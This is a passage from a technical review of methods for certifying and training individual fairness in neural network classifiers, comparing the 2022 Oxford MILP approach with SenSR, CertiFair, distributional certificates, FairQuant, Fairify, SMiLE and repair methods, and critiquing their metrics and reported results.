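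The rise in balanced accuracy may come from how the training batches were drawn rather than from fairness. SenSR's original code draws equal numbers from each class for every batch, which by itself makes a network predict the rarer class more often. Benussi and colleagues adapted that code but do not say whether they kept this feature. Yurochkin and colleagues trained an ordinary network on Adult with balanced batches and got a balanced accuracy of 0.829, which SenSR lowered to 0.789. Their SenSR network had an accuracy of 0.787, well above the 0.694 in the Oxford rerun, so the rerun may not show SenSR at its best.

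Different training settings also weaken the comparison with FTU. On Adult, the FTU networks trained for 35 epochs with a regularisation setting of 0.0125, while the SenSR and MILP networks trained for 400 epochs with a setting of 0.05. Regularisation penalises large weights, and smaller weights generally mean smaller differences in output, so some of the drop in δ* could come from the settings. The comparison between SenSR and MILP does not have this problem because they shared the same settings.

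Based on the averages in the table, MILP training improves on FTU by a factor of about 141 on Adult, 29 on Credit and 45 on German, and on SenSR by about 11, 3 and 54. The paper's headline figures, which cover networks with more than one hidden layer, are far larger, with average improvement factors of 78,598 over FTU and 27,739 over SenSR.

An average of ratios can become this large if a single denominator is close to zero. Two such architectures on four datasets would give eight ratios. If seven of them are 100 and the eighth is 0.6 divided by 0.000001, the average is about 75,000. At least one ratio to FTU must be 78,598 or more, because an average can't exceed its largest value. For outputs between 0 and 1, the MILP-trained network's δ* must then be at most 0.000013. The solver's precision was 0.00001, so a ratio of this size depends heavily on solver error, and the factors from the table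 are a better guide.

Results also varied between training runs, so a user has to certify the particular network they plan to use. Benussi and colleagues trained a network with one layer of eight neurons five times on each dataset, and say their MILP training gave the most consistent δ*. That is true on Adult, German and Crime, but on Credit the standard deviation was 0.12 for MILP training and 0.038 for FTU. Five non-negative numbers can only have a standard deviation of 0.12 if at least one of them is above 0.2. So unless the 0.12 is a misprint, at least one MILP-trained network had a δ* close to the FTU average of 0.230.

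### Cost and group fairness

FTU and SenSR took between 3 and 30 seconds to train a network. MILP training took about three hours on average, and 11 hours 50 minutes for two layers of 16 neurons on Credit. For a single layer of 100 neurons on Adult, MILP training took nine hours and reached a δ* of 0.0007, compared with 0.042 for SenSR. Benussi and colleagues point out that a user has to train the network only once, and that solving the MILPs for a batch in parallel would reduce the time. Later work replaces the MILP with interval bounds, which are much faster.

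These times suggest that an "epoch" here is probably a single batch, as in SenSR's code, rather than the usual full pass through the data. The smallest Adult network trained for 400 epochs in 121 minutes. If each epoch were a full pass, the last 200 would have required solving a MILP for each of roughly 36,000 training examples every epoch, or about seven million MILPs in total. That is about one per millisecond.

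The effect on group fairness was mixed. MILP training had a lower equalised odds difference than FTU on all three datasets, but only slightly on Adult, where it was still 0.600. SenSR did better than MILP training on Adult and German but worse than FTU on Credit. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* tested a similar loss, with interval bounds in place of the MILP, on three sets of US census data. The equalised odds measure was worse than with ordinary training on all three. For example, it rose from 0.027 to 0.081 when predicting income.

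### What a small δ* means

δ* limits the difference between two predicted probabilities, but a lender usually has to say yes or no. It is possible to make δ* tiny without changing a single decision.

Dividing the input to the income-only network's sigmoid by 100 gives σ(0.04x₁ − 0.02), and all scores then lie between 0.495 and 0.505. The two similar applicants whose scores differ most, (0.9375, 1) and (0.0625, 0), now get 0.504 and 0.496, so δ_max falls from 0.70 to 0.009. But 0.04x₁ − 0.02 is positive exactly when 4x₁ − 2 is, so with a threshold of 0.5, the first applicant still gets the loan and the second still doesn't.

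The same trick works for any classifier that ends in a sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so if its input varies by at most R, multiplying that input by a positive c limits every difference in output to cR/4. A small enough c therefore satisfies any δ above zero. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and the equalised odds difference depend only on the decisions, which don't change, and nothing else in the results table would show the difference. But the probabilities get worse. For applicant (0.9375, 1), the prediction loss rises from 0.160 to 0.684.

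This argument follows from the definition and does not show that the MILP-trained networks shrank their outputs in this way. Shrinking the outputs raises the prediction loss but lowers the fairness term, and for this applicant the total loss falls from 0.432 to 0.347. The Adult results, which pair a δ* of 0.006 with a gap of 0.600 between groups, are consistent with some shrinking. They don't prove it, because the groups may also differ in ways that the metric counts.

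A simple check would be to divide δ_max by the full range of the network's outputs. This gives 0.92 for the original income-only network and 0.88 for the scaled one, so scaling hardly helps. It gives 0.11 for the fairer network from the previous section, σ(4(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)).

Benussi and colleagues do not discuss scaling. The argument also applies to *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, which keeps a definition based on output differences. Other researchers avoid the problem by looking at decisions. Khedr and Shoukry call a network fair only if all similar people get the same class. Yurochkin and colleagues changed "husband" to "wife" in the Adult data and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. The prediction stayed the same for 93% of people with SenSR and 85% with an ordinary network. Dividing the sigmoid's input by 100 would leave both numbers unchanged.

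A small δ does limit differences in treatment if the decision is a lottery, as in Dwork and colleagues' original definition. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies how to turn such a lottery into fixed yes-or-no rules while treating similar people similarly. One of its procedures draws the threshold at random. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, applicants with scores of 0.504 and 0.496 get different decisions less than 1% of the time. The scaled network would then be fair in practice as well, but it would give every applicant roughly a 50% chance of a loan.

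## Other ways to certify individual fairness

A fairness certificate depends on which people it covers, how it defines similarity between them, and how much the outputs for similar people may differ. The method of Benussi and colleagues covers every pair of similar people in the input space, can measure similarity with several distance metrics, and limits the difference between the two people's scores. Other certifiers differ on at least one of these points, so certifying a larger network or reporting a higher percentage does not by itself mean a stronger guarantee.

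### Certificates before 2022

In 2020, John and colleagues checked individual fairness for all pairs of similar individuals, but only in linear and kernel models. Other researchers addressed neural networks that year by seeking a weaker guarantee.

Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, certify fairness for one person at a time. A regulator writes a rule for similarity, for example that two people are similar if they match on every category except race and their numerical features differ by at most a fixed amount. A data producer trains an encoder network that places similar people close together, and a data consumer trains a classifier on the encodings. For each applicant, the producer uses a MILP to find a box containing the encodings of everyone similar to that applicant. The consumer then proves that the classifier assigns the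 same class to every point in the box, without needing the rule or the applicant's original data. Training the encoder this way increased the number of certified people by up to 72.6% compared with standard methods.

Yeom and Fredrikson used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output with its average over many randomly perturbed copies of the input. The averaging limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, but in practice the average has to be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee is statistical.

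Urban and colleagues used static analysis, which proves properties of a program without running it. They required the output not to depend on the sensitive feature at all. Their tool, Libra, splits the input space and works forwards and backwards through the network to find regions where this holds. Libra takes several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons, according to *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024).

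| Method | Who the guarantee covers | Who counts as similar | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned representations (2020) | One given person and everyone similar | People who satisfy a written rule | Same class |
| Oxford MILP (2022) | Every pair | People within ε under d_fair | Score gap of at most δ* |
| CertiFair (2022) | Every pair | People within a tolerance on each feature | Same class |
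| Distributional certificates (2023) | The average person in populations near the data | People within ε under d_fair | Limit on the average score gap |
| FairQuant (2024) | A stated share of the input space | People who differ only in the sensitive feature | Same class |

### Two copies of one network

Khedr and Shoukry posted *CertiFair* in May 2022, nine days after the Oxford paper appeared. Like the Oxford MILP, *CertiFair* uses two copies of the network, but it joins them into a single "product network" that existing verifiers can handle. Each layer's weight matrix appears twice on the diagonal of a larger matrix, with zeros elsewhere, so the copies never mix. The input is the data of two people placed end to end, and an added final layer outputs 1 if the two classes differ and 0 if they match. The idea comes from software verification, where a "product program" runs two copies of a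 program side by side.

The verifier, PeregriNN, first replaces each ReLU with a triangle that contains it. If no two similar people can get different classes even with these looser constraints, the network is fair. Otherwise PeregriNN refines the approximation until it proves the network fair or finds a real pair that violates fairness. The check is complete for ReLU networks, although it may take a very long time.

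Khedr and Shoukry split the input space into one partition for each combination of categories, and report the share of partitions that pass. Their tests show that local checks can be misleading. On the Adult dataset, with a tolerance of 0.03, all the neighbourhoods of the training data passed, but only 66% of the partitions did.

They also train for fairness by penalising an upper limit on the score gap between any two people, similar or not. They prove that a network is fair if this penalty reaches zero, but such a network gives everyone the same score. In practice, they stop well short of zero and verify the trained network. On the Adult dataset, with tolerances on the numerical features, the share of certified partitions rose from 6.4% to 100%, and accuracy fell from 84.55% to 82.34%. These networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

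The 100% result has a drawback, because a network that passes for every pair cannot use income in its decisions. Suppose income runs from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.05. Someone at 0.40 must get the same class as someone at 0.45, who must get the same class as someone at 0.50, and so on. Twenty such steps connect the poorest applicant to the richest, so income cannot change the class. The same is true of every numerical feature with a positive tolerance, unless its possible values are farther apart than the tolerance. The certified Adult network must therefore have relied almost entirely on categories such as occupation.

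A limit on score gaps does not have this problem. With δ = 0.05, the same twenty steps allow the score to rise gradually from 0 to 1. However, two similar people on either side of the lender's threshold can still get different decisions. A rule that requires the same class for all similar pairs is only practical if it allows no tolerance on the features that the network needs, and most later certifiers use this kind of rule.

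### Sampling people instead of covering everyone

Wicker, Laurenti and Patane, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later studied Bayesian neural networks with Alice Doherty. Such a network averages its predictions over many draws of its random weights. Doherty and colleagues draw random people from the input space and, for each one, use gradients to search for the similar person whose score differs most. They then take the smallest δ that holds for the whole sample.

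Their statistical bound implies that if 738 random people all pass, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of people violate that δ. This assumes that the search finds each person's worst match. The bound also doesn't limit how badly the remaining 5% might fare, so it is useful evidence but not a worst-case proof.

Bayesian networks usually had lower estimated unfairness than ordinary networks of the same size. With the more exact of two training methods, averaging 50 sampled networks instead of using one halved the estimate. Averaging separately trained ordinary networks made almost no difference. Doherty and colleagues suggest that Bayesian averaging may reduce the size of the gradients. Smaller gradients can also make a gradient search less effective, so some of the advantage may be an artifact of the measurement.

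### The three-year-old billionaire

*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, by Wicker, Vihari Piratla and Adrian Weller, objects that a global certificate must cover even a "three-year-old billionaire" who applies for a small business loan. This is a serious problem for the 2022 method because a single impossible pair can determine δ*.

Part of this problem is easy to fix. A MILP accepts any linear constraint, so a lender can exclude applicants under 18. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) similarly lets users restrict a check to a target group, such as salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. But users can't write rules for every unrealistic combination of 40 or more features.

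Wicker and his co-authors instead start from observed people. They use δ for the similarity threshold and ε for the output gap, but this paragraph keeps the 2022 paper's notation, which has the letters the other way round. Around each person x, they find a box that contains everyone within distance ε of x. If the distance is √(zᵀS⁻¹z), where z is the difference between two people, feature i can change by at most ε√S_ii. The sides of the box are parallel to the original feature axes, so interval arithmetic can carry its lower and upper limits through the network. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. The width of the resulting output interval is an upper bound on the score gap between any two people in the box.

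The faster method gives looser bounds when the metric mixes features. In the earlier two-feature example, the metric ignores differences along (0.6, 0.8), so an axis-aligned box around the applicant (0.5, 0.5) at ε = 0.1 fills the whole input space. For the fairer network, σ(4(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)), the interval bound is 0.88, although nobody similar to this applicant has a score more than 0.10 away. The rotated box in the 2022 method is exact in this case.

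On the Income task, which uses US census data, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and computed the local bound for 1,000 test individuals at ε = 0.05. The average bound was 0.895 for SenSR and 0.076 for a network trained with interval bounds in its loss. Their accuracies were 0.782 and 0.771, respectively. The gap in the bounds probably exaggerates the gap in fairness, because interval bounds are often very loose for networks trained without them, and this looseness may account for most of SenSR's 0.895.

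### From individuals to populations

Wicker and his co-authors use a Wasserstein ball to cover people outside the sample. The ball contains every population that could be produced by changing the features of the people in the sample by at most γ on average. The certificate is meant to limit the average score gap in any of these populations.

To compute the bound, they enlarge each person's similarity radius from ε to ε + φ_i, where φ_i is the part of the budget spent on person i. The larger neighbourhood contains both the altered person and everyone similar to them. They then look for the division of the budget that maximises the average bound. With γ = 0.1, the bound on Income was 0.995 for SenSR and 0.130 for interval training. Training directly on the distributional bound lowered it to 0.042, but accuracy fell to 0.725, compared with 0.820 for FTU.

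These figures are guarantees only if the optimiser finds the best division of the budget. The paper argues that it will, because each person's bound rises continuously with φ_i, but a sum of such functions can have several peaks. Suppose a network gives the score σ(20x), two observed applicants both have x = 1, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.5. Dividing the budget equally gives a bound of 0.0003, and the gradient is the same for both applicants because they are identical. But the adversary could use the whole budget to move one applicant to x = 0. That applicant's score would differ by 0.38 from the score at x = 0.1, so the average gap would be at least 0.19.

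A Lagrangian bound can fix the method by applying a penalty to each unit of the budget used and maximising each person's term separately. Any non-negative penalty gives a valid upper bound. The local certificates do not have the problem that this bound fixes.

Even a correct average doesn't guarantee that each person is treated fairly, which is the main promise of individual fairness. An average gap of 0.076 could mean a gap of 1 for 7.6% of people and none for the rest. The average is also subject to sampling error, which by the paper's formula can be about 0.043 for 1,000 people at 95% confidence. In return, the certificate can help assess how fair a network is to people outside the population it was trained on. Wicker and his co-authors trained networks on Californians, estimated γ from the differences between states, and compared their bounds with local certificates for people elsewhere.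 The upper bounds were loose but reasonably close, especially for networks trained for distributional fairness.

### How large a network can be

The same paper describes earlier global methods as limited to "a few dozen hidden neurons", citing a network with 32 hidden units that took up to 12 hours to train. Training needs many MILPs, while certifying a finished network needs only one, which could explain how Benussi and colleagues certified networks with 2,048-neuron layers. The limit is also plausible for tight global bounds, because the bounds computed in three minutes for these large networks may be far above δ_max.

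The 2023 method trained a network with 4,096 neurons in less than an hour on a laptop. Fast training at this size does not imply a tight certificate, because the version that was timed penalises a lower bound on unfairness, found by gradient search, and the certified upper bounds grew looser as networks became larger.

### People who differ only in the sensitive feature

Most recent work uses a narrower definition, in which two people are similar only if they match on everything except the sensitive feature. A network that never receives this feature passes automatically. The income-only network from the earlier example would get a perfect result, although its scores differ by up to 0.70 between applicants who are similar under the learned metric. The narrow definition is useful for auditing networks that receive the sensitive feature, but it does not detect unfairness that arises through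 proxies.

Biswas and Rajan check this property with a solver for logical formulas. Their tool, Fairify, divides the input space into partitions and removes neurons that are always inactive within a partition. If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that merely seem inactive, and the proof then applies only to the smaller network. Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks, the largest with 318 neurons by their count. They found violations in 22 and could not determine whether the other three had any, so they certified no network as a whole.

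Kim and colleagues replace the solver with interval arithmetic. One of their examples is a hiring network that uses an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience, which makes 30 pairs of a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. Intervals for the whole input space are too wide to be conclusive, so they split the space by interview score and prove that all 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5 get equal treatment. They keep splitting the rest and report the share of the space they have certified.

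The largest network Kim and colleagues tested had 10,000 hidden neurons but only six inputs. In 101 seconds, their tool certified 97.6% of the input space as fair and proved the rest unfair. For a network trained on the Adult dataset, with 13 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, it certified only 19%. These percentages give every combination of features equal weight, so implausible applicants count as much as typical ones. Kim and colleagues compared their tool with Fairify but not with the 2022 method, which uses a different definition of fairness.

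Zhang and Sun did run the 2022 method. They used networks with 124 hidden neurons and measured how many people in the test data kept the same class when their sensitive feature changed:

| Dataset and feature | Ordinary training | MILP training (2022) | Distributional training (2023) | Zhang and Sun's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 96.4% | 94.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| German, age | 88.5% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |
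| Health, gender | 64.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Law, gender | 25.6% | 98.6% | 90.4% | 100% |

MILP training did worse than ordinary training in three of their nine tests, including two in the table. This can happen because MILP training targets score gaps, not changes of class.

Zhang and Sun's own method starts from a network that Fairify has proved fair, which is easy to do because the network's output is nearly constant. During training, they randomly replace the sensitive feature in some examples so that its influence cancels out on average. They say this keeps the network provably fair, but their central theorem is only that the updated network is "expected" to be fair, and its proof relies on approximations for small updates. The 100% results come from test data. They also trained a network with 8.4 million parameters, but proving it fair would still require checking the finished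 network.

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) does check the finished network. It confines the output of a large network's hidden layers between the outputs of two much smaller networks, then applies a linear output layer. A solver can search for violations using only these limits, so the difficulty of the proof depends on the small networks. Training penalises the violations found and continues until the solver can prove that none remain. All the reported fairness models reached this point.

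The guarantee limits how far the input to the final sigmoid can change when only race changes. The strictest limit for predicting reoffending was 0.2, which keeps probabilities within 0.05 of each other, while the loosest limit for law school admission was 5, which allows them to differ by up to 0.85. Francobaldi and colleagues compared their method with CertiFair and generally got higher accuracy with similar or better fairness, but they did not test it against the 2022 method.

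Repair is another option when a network is already in use. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) start with people whom the network treats unfairly. They first adjust the hidden layers, then use a MILP to choose new weights for the last layer so that everyone similar to each of these people gets the same class. The proof covers only these people and those similar to them. Across the whole input space, they measured an average fairness improvement of 93%, compared with 73% for the best earlier repair method.

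In their 2023 survey, Kwiatkowska and Zhang described both scaling and metrics beyond ℓp distances as unsolved problems. Later work has made more progress on scaling than on metrics. Of all these methods, only the 2022 method bounds the score gap for every pair under a learned distance. *SMiLE* might do the same for larger networks, because its solver accepts linear constraints and the 2022 method's rotated box is defined entirely by such constraints.
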